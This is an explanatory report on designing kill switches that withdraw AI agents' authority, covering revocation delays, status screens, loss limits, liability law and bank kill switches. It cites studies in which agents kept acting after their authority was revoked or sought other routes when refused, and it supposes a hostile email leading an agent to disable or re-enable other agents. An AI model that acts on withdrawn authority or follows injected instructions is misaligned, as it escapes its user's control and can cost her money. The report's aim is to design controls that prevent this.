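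A revocation can also fail to reach the last point on its route even when every earlier point reports success. For *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a test network of 16 cloud machines around Keycloak, an open-source identity server. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver was supposed to forward it to four gateways that controlled access to files and a database. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

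That receiver acknowledged the revocation and saved it, but its four gateways kept accepting the old authority. In each of 30 trials, 112 of 225 attempted actions took effect. A second set of 30 trials on newly set-up machines gave the same result. No action took effect when the connection worked. About half the actions took effect because the experiment cut off half the gateways, so the figure doesn't measure how often such failures happen in practice. An acknowledgement doesn't prove that a revocation is being enforced, even if the receiver has saved it, and the 204 reply in Parecki's draft is weaker evidence of enforcement than that.

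Liu and colleagues also ran a live AI agent through ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and revoked its authority after its first action. When the revocation reached the gateway, the agent made 31 more attempts, all of which failed. When it didn't, 344 attempts got through and 145 of them changed something. Unlike Zhu and Wang's test, this one used a real identity server, real files and a real database, but the researchers had built the gateways themselves.

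A switch could also notify the agents directly. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with a written rule about when they had authority to act, then withdrew that authority partway through. Without a notice, all five usually finished the task, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all the unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma. Notices let a cooperative agent stop cleanly, but Ruth still needs fences for agents that ignore them.

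A refused agent may also try another route. In the same study, agents that could no longer publish software to live users published it to a separately authorized test area in 11 of 12 cases. This was proper behaviour, because their instructions named that area as a fallback. But if Ruth's switch misses one permission, an agent refused elsewhere might well use that one.

### What no revocation undoes

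Revocation affects only future actions. An email that has left Ruth's mail provider stays in the recipient's mailbox, and a settled payment stays with the shop. Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude undoing earlier actions, erasing information someone has already seen and reversing physical events.

Some effects can be offset. Ruth can move a meeting back, write to the people who received the strange messages or ask the shop for a refund. Each of these is a new action that needs its own authority. She has just withdrawn all her agents' authority, so she will have to do the clean-up herself or grant new permissions for it.

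Copied data is harder to deal with, because Ruth may not know what an agent or thief has copied, and no service can take it back. She can change a copied password so that the copy is useless, but she can't do the same for a private letter or a medical record.

### What an honest status screen would show

Suppose Ruth activates the switch at 9:00 in the evening and looks at its status screen five minutes later. An honest screen might look like this:

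| Permission | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Stopped at 9:01 | Agents sent two messages before 9:00 and one more before the provider blocked them. Review these messages. |
| Calendar | Not confirmed | The provider has received the revocation but hasn't confirmed that it is refusing the agent. The agent's token expires at 9:40. |
| Code | Still open | An API key in a settings file still works. Delete it at the code host. |
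| Phone | Stopped at 9:00 | Agents can no longer read the screen or tap buttons. |
| Card | Still open | The payment service is refusing new requests, but a hotel booking from 8:50 is waiting in a queue. Contact the hotel to cancel it. |

The three labels correspond to Zhu and Wang's verdicts. "Stopped" should mean that the service has put up its fence and accounted for earlier work, including messages scheduled for later. If the service has only acknowledged receiving the command, the label should be "Not confirmed". "Still open" should appear whenever the switch has identified something that can still act, preferably with a step Ruth can take.

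The heading should match the worst status listed, so here it would read "Some agents can still act". A progress bar at 40% would be less useful, because Ruth needs to know that the card is among the permissions still open.

The calendar agent's token will expire at 9:40, but its line should change to "Stopped" only after the provider also confirms that no queued work remains, since the agent may have left a meeting change in a queue. If an action gets through after a service has reported that it stopped, the screen should keep showing that action even when a later report is clean. The monitor that Liu and colleagues built for their Keycloak tests keeps violations on record the same way.

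The screen also needs to explain why any shared agent is still running. For the testing agent, it could show "Still working for another user, without your authority". It should leave out Omar's name unless he has agreed to share it, because Ruth's emergency doesn't entitle her to know what his agents are doing.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, recommends giving administrators a similar record of how long the revocation took to spread, which actions finished beforehand and what exposure remains. The system would also report any agents it couldn't reach and call in a person if the revocation took longer than promised. Ruth needs the same information in plainer words, and a list of the services the switch contacted. Without that list, she might assume the switch had also covered an old account she never connected to it.

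Few services can supply this evidence today, so an accurate screen would often show "Not confirmed" for agents that had stopped. That would worry some users needlessly, but a false "Stopped" would be worse, because Ruth might put her phone away while the hotel booking went through.

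## Setting a deadline for revocation

A useful deadline for revocation has to specify when the clock starts and when it stops. Otherwise, two companies running the same system could truthfully report that their kill switches take two seconds and two and a half hours. The length of the deadline should depend on how much harm an agent can do before its authority is withdrawn.

### When the clock starts and stops

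Suppose that one of Ruth's evenings goes like this:

- **8:40.** Ruth sees a strange charge and begins to suspect an agent.
- **9:00.** She presses the switch, which asks her to prove who she is.
- **9:06.** She finds her recovery code and the switch accepts her request. Two seconds later, it has sent a command to every service.
- **9:40.** Her calendar provider becomes the last service to start refusing the agents.
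- **11:10.** The last service accounts for its queued work, which completes the proof that nothing more can happen on her authority.

| Clock starts when | Until the switch has sent every command | Until the last service refuses | Until the proof is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth becomes suspicious | 26 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Ruth presses the switch | 6 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
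| The switch accepts her request | 2 seconds | 34 minutes | 2 hours 4 minutes |

The exposure window is the best measure of how well revocation limits harm. Here, it is the 40 minutes between Ruth pressing the switch and the last refusal.

Starting the clock at acceptance would leave out the six minutes Ruth spent looking for a recovery code. Her agents could still spend money during that time, and the switch's designer chose to require the code. Starting it at suspicion would include the 20 minutes she took to decide. Her agents could do harm in that time too, and an alert from her bank might shorten it, but no service can know when she began to worry or promise how fast she will decide.

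It is too early to stop the clock when the switch has sent its commands. If the question is when Ruth can put her phone away, the clock can reasonably stop when the proof is complete, because a service may refuse new requests while an old job is still in its queue. A provider should therefore promise two deadlines, one for refusing the agents' new requests and a longer one for accounting for their earlier work.

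Claimed times for containing a program can be even shorter. Blycha and colleagues report a claim by the chipmaker NVIDIA that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area. That figure measures only how long one machine takes to contain one program, so Ruth's calendar provider could still accept a copied token long afterwards.

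### From a delay to a loss

Suppose an agent can take at most *r* actions a minute and the exposure window lasts *W* minutes. The number of actions it can take after activation is then at most:

N = r × W

If each action can cost at most *a* dollars, the loss is at most:

L = r × a × W

Liu and colleagues suggest a similar limit when they discuss what their VERA method leaves out. They propose that any system for delivering revocations should allow for *v*(TTL + δ) operations under withdrawn authority, where *v* is the agent's rate of operations, TTL ("time to live") is the lifetime of its credential, and δ is the propagation delay. They did not test this limit.

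In the worst case, the command's delay and the token's lifetime add up. Suppose Ruth's command takes 30 seconds to reach the authorization server, and her agent renews a five-minute token just before the command arrives. If the payment service checks only whether the token has expired, the agent can keep paying for five and a half minutes after she pressed the switch, which allows 11 payments at a rate of two a minute.

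Now suppose that each payment can be as large as $100, so the agent can spend up to $200 a minute.

| Exposure window | Where such a delay might come from | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The longest delay Microsoft warns of for its revocation events | $3,000 |
| 1 hour | A common lifetime for an access token | $12,000 |
| 28 hours | The longest token lifetime in Microsoft's system | $336,000 |

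Ruth can set a deadline by working backwards from the loss she is willing to accept. If that is $200, and losses run at $200 a minute, the window can last at most one minute.

These are upper limits, and most cards would be declined long before $336,000. They also hold only if the payment service enforces the rate, because an agent that usually pays twice a minute may pay fifty times a minute when something has gone wrong.

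If the service resets its payment counter at the start of every minute, the agent can make two payments at 9:00:59 and two more at 9:01:01, which costs Ruth $400 in two seconds. Counting the payments made in the previous 60 seconds prevents this. If payments that the agent submitted before activation go through afterwards, they are in addition to those the limit allows.

### A spending cap can replace speed

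Suppose Ruth's payment service also caps her agents' combined spending at $500 a day. At full speed, they reach the cap in two and a half minutes. After that, a slow revocation costs her nothing more until the cap resets.

With the cap, a 15-minute window and a one-hour window each cost Ruth at most $500, provided that neither runs past midnight. The 28-hour window can cost more because it can include parts of three calendar days. If she presses the switch at 9:00 p.m., the window ends at 1:00 a.m. two days later, so a cap that resets at midnight would let the agents spend $1,500. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period would limit them to $1,000.

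The cap affects how quickly the payment service must act on Ruth's command. If she can accept losing $500, it has until midnight. If she can accept losing only $200, it still has to act within a minute, unless she lowers the cap to $200.

A spending cap also limits losses before anyone presses the switch. Ruth activated the switch 20 minutes after she first became suspicious. In that time, an agent without a cap could have spent $4,000, more than it could spend in a 15-minute exposure window. A revocation deadline does not cover those minutes, or a night when she is asleep. For payments, a modest cap would probably protect her more than a faster switch.

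The payment service has to enforce the cap and count all the agents' spending together. Five agents with separate daily caps of $500 could spend $2,500 in a day. If Ruth's card is saved with two payment services that don't share a count, each would allow the full amount. A cap inside the agent's own software would do little to stop a thief with a copied token.

Caps also interfere with legitimate work. An agent with a $500 cap can't book a $700 flight until Ruth raises the cap, and she has to do this somewhere her agents can't reach, or they could raise it themselves.

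Some harms can't be measured as a count or a total. Blycha and colleagues discuss an example from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, in which an agent runs an online business profitably by dubious methods. A cap on the value of each deal and a list of approved trading partners would not prevent the agent from misleading customers about prices. A user who discovers this kind of conduct needs to be able to revoke the agent's authority, however low the caps are.

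### Why an average misleads

Suppose Ruth's switch covers ten services, all of which can spend her money. Nine refuse her agents after ten seconds, and the tenth takes an hour. An agent that nine services have refused can spend the rest of the hour paying through the tenth, so at $200 a minute Ruth could lose $12,000. An estimate based on the average delay, a little over six minutes, would put the loss at only about $1,230.

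Averages over many evenings have the same fault. If a service refuses after ten seconds on 99 occasions and after 28 hours on the hundredth, its average delay is about 17 minutes, even though nearly all users lose almost nothing and one is exposed for more than a day.

Promising that each service will meet its deadline 99% of the time is better, but the chance that every service is on time falls as the number of services grows. If ten services fail independently, the chance that all ten are on time is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so about one activation in ten would leave at least one service late. For all ten to meet their deadlines 99% of the time, each would have to do so about 99.9% of the time.

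A provider should therefore publish the longest delay it allows at each service, along with how often it misses that limit. Permissions that the switch can't revoke, such as the API key in Ruth's settings file, can't have a deadline, so including them in an average would make no sense.

### Different deadlines for different actions

The 40-minute delay at Ruth's calendar provider would probably do little harm, but the same delay at her payment service could cost her $8,000. A sensible deadline depends on how fast an agent can act, how much damage each action can do, and whether Ruth can reverse the action.

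The harm an agent can do by reading mail is easy to underestimate, because reading changes nothing in the mailbox. An agent that reads 50 messages a second could copy 20,000 of them in under seven minutes, and Ruth could not get the copies back. With a limit of ten messages a minute, the agent could read only 150 in a 15-minute window.

One reasonable set of deadlines for Ruth might be:

| What the agent can do | Can Ruth undo it? | Deadline | A limit that would permit a slower one |
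|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | No | 10 seconds | Ten messages a minute |
| Send mail | No | 1 minute | Only people she has written to before |
| Pay by card | Sometimes, with a refund | 1 minute | $200 a day |
| Publish code | Partly, since users may already have installed it | 1 minute | Her approval for each release |
| Edit the calendar | Yes | 1 hour | None needed |

These figures are judgements, and other users would choose differently. A doctor whose agent manages patients' appointments couldn't wait an hour for the calendar.

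A single deadline for all permissions would have to be short enough for the most dangerous one. The calendar provider would then have to check for revocations every few seconds and refuse agents within seconds of losing contact with the authorization server, which is a lot to require just to protect meetings Ruth can move back.

### Deadlines in existing law and industry rules

Lawmakers and industry bodies have set time limits for withdrawing other kinds of access. The closest parallel for a private user is the US credit freeze, which stops a credit bureau from sharing a person's credit report with most lenders, so that a thief can't easily borrow in that person's name.

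The U.S. Code's *§ 1681c–1* gives a credit bureau one business day to place a freeze requested by phone or online, and three business days if the request comes by mail. The bureau must lift a freeze within one hour of a phone or online request, or within three business days of a mailed one. In each case, the consumer must prove her identity. After placing a freeze, the bureau has five business days to send her a confirmation.

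Ruth would want the opposite, with authority withdrawn quickly and restored more slowly. The law presumably favours fast lifting because a borrower may be waiting for a loan, while a thief usually needs some time to open an account. An agent that already has Ruth's card could use it immediately. A deadline in business days also excludes weekends, so a bureau that receives a request on Friday evening may have until Monday.

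A credit freeze has a clear end point, because the bureau that records it also enforces it. The same is true of Ruth's payment service. But a freeze doesn't block everyone. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, points out that the law doesn't cover requests for credit reports by employers, insurers, or landlords checking tenants.

The consumer also has to freeze each report herself. The FTC, a US consumer-protection agency, told people to contact all three national bureaus, which means three requests, each with its own deadline. The same statute contains a better model for a global switch. A consumer who suspects fraud can ask one bureau for a fraud alert, which warns lenders to check an applicant's identity. That bureau must refer the alert to the other two, and they must act as though she had asked them directly. The provision doesn't specify how many hours the referral may take.

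The European Union's eIDAS regulation covers qualified certificates, which let people sign documents electronically with the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. A company that decides to revoke a certificate it issued must publish the revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request. The revocation takes effect on publication.

The issuer meets the deadline when it makes the revocation information available, even if nobody has looked at it yet. It must let anyone who relies on a certificate check its status automatically and free of charge. A signature made after the revocation is published fails validation, because the certificate has to be valid at the time of signing. The person who receives the document is responsible for checking the certificate's status.

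The 24-hour rule also applies to qualified electronic attestations of attributes, which are certified statements about a person. If a provider issued Ruth's permission for an agent in that form, the rule would presumably cover it. Revocation of a qualified signing certificate is permanent, but member states may allow temporary suspension, which would suit a user who expects to use her agents again.

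For website certificates, the deadlines come from the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate authorities and browser makers. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* set different limits for different reasons:

- **24 hours** if the certificate's owner asks for revocation in writing, or if the authority obtains evidence that somebody else has the secret key.
- **5 days** for most other problems, such as evidence of misuse or inaccurate information, although the authority should try to act within 24 hours.
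- **7 days** for a certificate that lets another organization issue certificates.

An owner doesn't have to give a reason to qualify for the 24-hour limit. When other people report a problem, the authority investigates and may consider who is complaining. A global switch could make the same distinction. Ruth's own command should take effect without her having to explain it, while a stranger's report about her agents needs checking first.

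This deadline covers the time from when the certificate authority receives a report or request until it publishes the revocation. The rules advise browsers and other software to check for revocation but don't require it. They also exempt short-lived certificates.

| Rule | Longest time allowed | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit freeze, by phone or online | 1 business day to place, 1 hour to lift | The bureau receives the consumer's request | The bureau places or lifts the freeze |
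| eIDAS, qualified certificates | 24 hours | The issuer receives the request | The issuer publishes the revocation |
| CA/Browser Forum, website certificates | 24 hours or 5 days, depending on the reason | The authority receives a request or report | The authority publishes the revocation |

Certificate authorities have often missed their revocation deadlines. A forum post, *issuance to subscribers who cannot tolerate prompt revocation*, cites many incident reports in which the owner of a faulty certificate couldn't replace it in time, or hadn't invested enough to be able to. Mozilla's *DigiCert*, a public incident record, describes a large certificate authority that delayed revocations while several major customers struggled to replace their certificates within 24 hours. According to one comment in the record, the guidelines are ambiguous about when the time limit should start.

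Businesses still face this pressure. *Certificate Revocation* (Zurfluh, 2026), an article published by a security company in late August, treats the 24-hour limit as a threat to service availability. A company that depends on its agents may likewise press a provider to delay a revocation. A deadline is easier to keep if the user has another way to do the work, even if only by hand.

These deadlines are far too long for agents that can spend money. At $200 a minute, a 24-hour limit would let Ruth's agents spend $288,000. The proposals written for agents don't set a figure. Liu and colleagues give a formula for calculating one, and Blycha and colleagues leave the periods to contracts between the parties.

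### Who bears the loss in between

An agent may do something costly before the deadline passes, however short the deadline is. Suppose Ruth's agent has booked rooms at the same hotel for months. She withdraws its authority at 9:00, but the hotel hasn't heard and accepts another booking at 9:05.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which is what the principal has allowed, from ostensible authority, which is what the principal has led others to believe the agent may do. Revocation ends the actual authority, but Blycha and colleagues explain that the principal can still be bound to somebody who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. They cite the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority. The man was still bound to a trader who didn't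 know this, because he had earlier presented the agent as authorized.

On that reasoning, Ruth might have to pay for the room. A court would first have to decide whether the doctrine applies to software, which isn't a legal person. It might instead treat the agent as a tool and the booking as Ruth's own act, which wouldn't help her much. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

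A stolen token is a harder case. Ruth never presented the thief to the hotel as her agent, but his booking arrives with the same credential as all the earlier ones, so the hotel can't tell the difference. It isn't obvious whether Ruth or the hotel should bear the loss.

Giving notice is also difficult when agents work this fast. A person who dismisses a human agent can write to the businesses the agent dealt with, but Ruth's agents may have dealt with dozens of businesses in a day, some through sub-agents, and she may not know their names.

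Payment law can move the loss from the customer to her bank once she notifies it. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a customer generally bears no loss from a lost, stolen or misappropriated card after she reports it, unless she acted fraudulently. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a customer gives somebody else the means to pay from her account, that person's payments count as authorized until she tells the bank that they no longer are.

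If rules like these covered Ruth's agents, her liability would depend on when the bank received her notice. Suppose the notice reaches the bank at 9:01, but the bank keeps accepting the agent's payments until 9:15. Of the $3,000 the agent could spend after 9:00, Ruth would be liable for up to $200 and the bank for $2,800. This seems fair, since only the bank could have shortened the 14-minute delay.

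Applying the rules to agents is less simple. Ruth connected the agent to her card herself, so it is hard to call it a thief, and a bank might argue that she authorized whatever it bought. Regulation E's wording about other people fits better, but it concerns a person, and an agent isn't one. It is also unclear whether an automatic message from a kill switch would count as the customer's notice, particularly if it went to a payment service rather than the bank that issued her card. The switch should therefore also notify the issuer and record when the notice arrived.

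Blycha and colleagues propose to settle such questions in advance. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would enter each AI agent in a registry that links it to a responsible person or company. The parties would sign contracts that software can also check, and a program called a legal interlock would check each of the agent's actions against them before allowing it.

The design includes a "legal kill switch", which works roughly as follows:

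1. A trigger occurs, such as an instruction from the responsible person or a finding that the agent has broken a contract.
2. Any notice period, or time to put things right, that the contract provides runs out.
3. A control system withdraws the agent's authority, invalidates every credential derived from it, and sends the revocation to the agent's interlock.
4. The revocation spreads to the interlocks of the businesses it deals with, which then refuse it.
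5. The registry records the revocation.

The system records separately when the agent's legal authority ends and when the agent actually stops, and the contract specifies who pays for losses between the two. If a business hasn't received the revocation, its interlock keeps accepting the agent's credential until the credential expires, so the expiry time limits the gap. A contract can also provide that a recorded revocation counts as notice. A business that ignored a failed check would then struggle to claim it had relied on the agent in good faith.

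The notice periods make sense when two companies disagree about whether an agent has broken a contract, but they would be dangerous in Ruth's case. A 30-minute wait before revocation took effect could cost her $6,000, and the system could still report a fast revocation if it started timing only after the wait. Her own instruction to stop should take effect without a notice period. Where a full stop would itself cause a serious loss, AULA can narrow what an agent may do instead of revoking everything.

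AULA's rules on loss and notice depend on contracts, and Ruth has no contract with most of the businesses her agents deal with. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a registry entry counts as notice to outsiders depends on legislation. Without a law that makes it count, a hotel that had never heard of the registry could argue that it had accepted the 9:05 booking in good faith.

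## Proving identity in an emergency: switching agents off and back on

Ruth spent six minutes looking for a recovery code, which at $200 a minute could have cost her $1,200. Requiring less proof of identity to use the switch could have spared her the search, but it would also have made it easier for a stranger to shut down her agents.

### The case for asymmetry

One way out is to ask for little proof when somebody switches agents off and much more when somebody switches them on. The argument for this runs as follows:

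1. In a real emergency, every minute spent proving identity adds to the loss.
2. A false activation is cheap, because the user only has to manage without her agents for a while.
3. A false activation is reversible, because she can switch the agents on again.
4. Switching off should therefore need little proof.
5. A false restoration gives authority back to a thief or a faulty agent, and a genuine user can usually wait, so switching on should need a great deal.

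Stricter rules for switching agents back on make a false activation of the kill switch last longer and do more harm. If Ruth had to visit an office that was closed until Monday, a prank on Friday night would leave her without her agents all weekend.

How well the premises hold depends on who is using the switch and who else might.

| Situation | Is delay costly? | Is a false activation cheap? | Can the user reverse it? |
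|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has Ruth's unlocked phone | Yes | Usually | Not if she needs the phone to prove who she is |
| Ruth is locked out of her account | Yes, and she may never get through | Usually | Only after she recovers the account |
| Ruth has an abusive partner | Yes, if he uses an agent to watch her | No, if she depends on her agents | Only if he can't block her |
| A business runs on agents | Yes | No | Often slowly |
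| An agent holds Ruth's own session | Yes | Usually | Yes, but the agent might reverse a real activation too |

A thief who takes Ruth's phone while it is unlocked has most of what she would use to prove her identity. Text-message codes arrive on it, her email is open, and an app may approve sign-ins. Even a seemingly strict check that relied on these would let the thief through and keep Ruth out. She needs to be able to activate the switch from a borrowed phone. The Australian bank Westpac has a lock called SafeBlock that works only for customers with an active security device, so a customer whose phone was that device presumably couldn't use SafeBlock after a theft. The thief has little reason to activate the switch, since he wants the agents to keep paying, though he might use it to disable an agent that warns Ruth about unusual spending.

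If Ruth has forgotten her password, or a thief has changed it, a strict check stops her from using the switch, and her agents carry on until she finds another way to reach each service. One remedy is a code that can only switch agents off. She would print it when she set up the switch and keep it in her bag. Anybody who found it could stop her agents but couldn't read her mail or spend her money, so she could store it less carefully than a password. PGP, a long-established system for encrypting email, similarly lets users prepare a revocation certificate in advance and publish it later to cancel a lost key.

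An abusive partner probably knows Ruth's birth date and can read the number on her card, so questions about personal facts would hardly slow him down. Unlike an ordinary thief, he may want her agents to stop. If one of them reads documents aloud because her sight is poor, or handles her messages to a lawyer, losing it for a day would do her real harm. She may also need the switch more urgently than most people, because he has connected an agent of his own to her mailbox. If she uses it, the notice should not appear on a device he can see. An off-only code that she keeps at work would serve her better than personal facts or a phone he can unlock.

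A business whose agents take orders loses sales as soon as somebody shuts them down, and GitHub warned the companies that use its credential controls that getting everything back may take far longer than the attack did. But a delay in shutting the agents down can also do more harm to a business than to Ruth, because its agents can usually spend more and reach more people than hers can. If only the owner can press the switch, nobody may be available to do it at three in the morning, but if any employee can, one who is angry could shut down every agent. The business might sensibly let a manager on duty suspend the agents in her own department but require a colleague's agreement to suspend the rest.

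A lock can also restrict a business less than a private customer. ANZ, another Australian bank, calls its Digital Padlock a last resort. For most customers, it closes digital access and blocks certain cards, but for customers of ANZ's separate internet bank for businesses, it closes only digital access. A business that activates it by mistake can therefore still pay by card.

An agent that works in Ruth's signed-in browser can click anything she can click, including the switch. A hostile email might lead it to turn off her other agents, but turning them back on would be more dangerous. If switching agents back on required only a signed-in session and a code sent by email, the agent could do it a minute after Ruth had shut them off. It could also remove the payment service beforehand from the list of services the switch contacts. Changing the switch's settings should therefore require as much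 proof of identity as switching agents back on.

### Bank kill switches in Singapore

Banks already use this asymmetry, and their kill switches are the closest working equivalent to Ruth's, although each covers only one bank. Phishing attacks cost about 790 customers of OCBC, a Singapore bank, S$13.7 million in December 2021 and January 2022, according to Tham's newspaper commentary *What does a bank's 'kill switch' kill?* (2024). OCBC introduced a switch that February. In June, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the banks, made such switches a general requirement. *Additional Measures to Strengthen the Security of Digital Banking* (2022), a joint announcement by the Association of Banks in Singapore and MAS, gave banks until 31 October 2022 to offer a switch that customers could operate themselves.

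An OCBC customer can activate the bank's kill switch in two ways (OCBC, 2022). She can phone the bank, choose the option to suspend her accounts, and enter her identity number and a card number. Or she can use her card and PIN at one of the bank's cash machines. Neither way requires her to speak to anyone. The phone route requires no PIN or password, so someone who found her wallet might well have everything needed to suspend her accounts. The cash machine requires stronger proof of identity, but she can't use it if her wallet is gone.

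Once the switch is on, no money can enter or leave the customer's accounts online, at a cash machine or at a branch. Staff then contact her to remove compromised access and replace cards. Only staff can lift the freeze, after verifying her instructions.

HSBC Singapore asks for less on the phone. The caller enters an identity, account or card number, then a phone-banking PIN. A customer without a PIN can skip that step by pressing the hash key. To get her access back, she has to visit a branch with her identity card or passport. DBS's *Safety Switch*, a customer guide from Singapore's largest bank, describes a check based on facts about the customer.

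| Bank | Proof needed to freeze by phone | How the customer regains access | Salary and standing payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCBC | Identity number and card number | Through staff, who verify her instructions | Blocked |
| HSBC Singapore | One identifying number, plus a PIN if she has one | At a branch, with an identity card or passport | Blocked, along with loan repayments |
| DBS | Card number and birth date, plus an identity number for Singaporeans | Through staff by phone, or at a branch | Continue unless she asks the bank to stop them |

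A false activation at OCBC or HSBC the day before payday stops the customer's salary from arriving. At HSBC, her loan repayment also fails, and the lender may charge her for it. She can't fix this from home because the switch has closed her online banking. HSBC's switch doesn't cover credit cards. Customers can usually block those in the bank's app, but the switch closes the app too, so a customer who activates it first has to phone the bank to block her card.

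Both banks also freeze joint accounts, so an abusive partner who shares an account with Ruth could activate the switch under his own name, with his own card, and cut her off from her money. Proof of identity wouldn't prevent this, because he is who he says he is and has the right to use the switch. A switch for agents should withdraw only the authority that the person activating it has delegated, so that Ruth's activation doesn't stop an agent from working for Omar.

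DBS avoids some of this disruption by letting salaries and existing Giro payments continue. Giro is a direct debit system in Singapore. A customer authorizes the other party once, and that party can then collect money without asking again, much as an agent can keep using a refresh token. Leaving Giro outside the switch cost one customer a lot of money.

In October 2024, the man called his bank, POSB, which is part of DBS, to freeze his cards and savings after a criminal had taken over his phone number and several of his accounts, including an e-wallet at the payments company Wise. A day later, the criminal could still top up the e-wallet from the frozen savings account through a Giro link, and sent S$3,000 abroad. Tham found that OCBC, Citibank and HSBC cut off Giro when a customer activates the kill switch, while DBS, POSB, UOB, Standard Chartered and Maybank leave it running.

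Customers may not know which kind of switch they have. ScamShield's *Kill Switch*, a Singapore government page for the public, lists standing instructions and recurring payments among the things that stop, but at DBS they continue by default. MAS told Tham that it expects banks to disclose what still works and let customers disable it. Likewise, if Ruth's switch leaves any permission in place for convenience, it should name that permission before she confirms and offer to withdraw it in the same step.

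### India's proposed stop switch

The Reserve Bank of India has been considering a similar requirement. In *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper published in April, it proposed a single control that would disable all digital payments from an account. A customer could switch payments back on at a branch, or online after stricter checks than usual. The bank lists accidental activation among the disadvantages. It also warns that such controls may fail when a fraudster has temporary access to the customer's device, as the thief holding Ruth's phone does.

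On 23 November, the bank followed this with draft rules that would require banks to offer a "stop switch". Panda (2026) reports in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* that the switch would block payments a customer initiates and prevent anyone from setting up new recurring payments or linking the account to a new payment app. Customers could use it at branches and cash machines, by phone or online. Banks would have to notify them immediately and keep a tamper-proof log.

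The switch would not block incoming money, existing recurring payments or the bank's own charges. Activating it by accident would therefore do much less harm than at OCBC or HSBC Singapore, because the customer's salary would still arrive and her rent would still be paid. But a recurring payment that a thief had set up a day earlier would also continue, as the Giro link did at POSB. If an agent had signed Ruth up for a costly subscription before she pressed the switch, those payments would continue too.

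To turn payments back on, the customer would have to pass a check at least as strict as the one for first enabling them. Press reports differ on whether she would also have to wait. According to Panda, banks may impose a cooling-off period. ETV Bharat's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Disable Debit Transactions, Protect Bank Customers* (2026) reports that banks "shall" impose either a cooling period or some other safeguard. The public can comment until 14 December. If the rules become final, they will apply from 1 July 2027, or earlier at banks that choose to, according to Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud*.

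A stop switch may do little about the frauds that now cost Indians most. The Reserve Bank of India says that criminals seldom take over accounts any more, and that most frauds trick customers into making the payment themselves. Indians reported 2.8 million digital-payment frauds in 2025, worth about 229 billion rupees. If a victim discovers the deception an hour later, the switch can only prevent further payments. The April paper also proposed a one-hour delay on larger transfers, which would have given people time to reconsider, but the November draft leaves it out.

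### Missing figures

No bank or regulator appears to have published how often customers activate these switches, how many activations are false or how much money the switches save. Some figures are available, but only for related measures. Three Singapore banks offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. Caproasia (2024) reported that customers had put S$5.4 billion into 61,000 of these accounts by mid-February 2024. ANZ says it prevented or recovered more than A$100 million in scam and fraud losses between October 2024 and June 2025, but that total covers all its measures, and the bank had only recently launched the Digital Padlock.

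A month before OCBC introduced its kill switch, it added a separate phone option for reporting fraud. The bank says more than 70% of the calls concerned other things, such as account balances and requests to waive a fee. These callers wanted to reach a person quickly, which the kill switch doesn't offer to the same degree, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate of false activations. But it suggests that people will use an emergency channel for ordinary errands if it seems faster.

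Singapore's banks have kept their switches for about four years. According to OCBC's later customer page, the freeze still blocks salaries and still can be lifted only by staff. This is weak evidence that false activations haven't become intolerable, but it doesn't show whether the same would be true of a switch for agents, which would cover many services and might attract different attackers.

### A model of the trade-off

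Without data, a simple model can at least show which quantities matter. The expected yearly cost of a particular identity check is:

yearly cost = g(Lt + fH) + m·a·C

The first part covers real emergencies, where *g* is the number of emergencies a year, *L* is the loss per minute while agents keep running, and *t* is the number of minutes the check takes. The real user fails the check with probability *f*, and then loses a further *H* before she stops the agents some other way. The second part covers hostile activations, where *m* is the number of attempts a year, *a* is the probability that an attempt passes the check, and *C* is the loss from a false activation.

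Suppose, using invented values, that Ruth has an emergency once every ten years (*g* = 0.1) and that somebody tries to misuse her switch once every fifty years (*m* = 0.02). Let *L* be $20 a minute, well below the $200 a minute her agents could spend at full speed, because a faulty agent usually won't cause the maximum loss. Let *H* be $5,000, which she would lose at that rate in a little over four hours.

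A light check, such as two numbers typed into a phone, might take one minute, turn Ruth away 1% of the time and let 30% of impostors through. If a false activation costs her $200, the yearly cost is:

0.1 × ($20 × 1 + 0.01 × $5,000) + 0.02 × 0.3 × $200 = $7.00 + $1.20 = $8.20

A strong check might take ten minutes, turn her away 20% of the time and let through one impostor in a thousand:

0.1 × ($20 × 10 + 0.2 × $5,000) + 0.02 × 0.001 × $200 ≈ $120

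The light check is far cheaper for Ruth. For a business that would lose $100,000 from a false activation, the light check costs $607 and the strong one costs $122, by the same calculation. The two checks cost the same when *C* is about $18,900.

The ten-minute delay accounts for $20 of the strong check's $120 cost, and the other $100 comes from the one emergency in five in which Ruth can't get through. A designer who wants a strong check should therefore worry more about making sure the real user passes than about making the check fast. If Ruth failed only 2% of the time, the strong check would cost $30.

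This also makes the off-only code attractive. Suppose it takes two minutes to find, is missing 5% of the times Ruth needs it, and lets 2% of impostors through.

| Check | Minutes (*t*) | Real user fails (*f*) | Impostor passes (*a*) | Yearly cost if *C* = $200 | Yearly cost if *C* = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 1% | 30% | $8 | $607 |
| Off-only code | 2 | 5% | 2% | $29 | $69 |
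| Strong | 10 | 20% | 0.1% | $120 | $122 |

On these numbers, the code is the cheapest of the three whenever a false activation costs between about $3,900 and $239,000.

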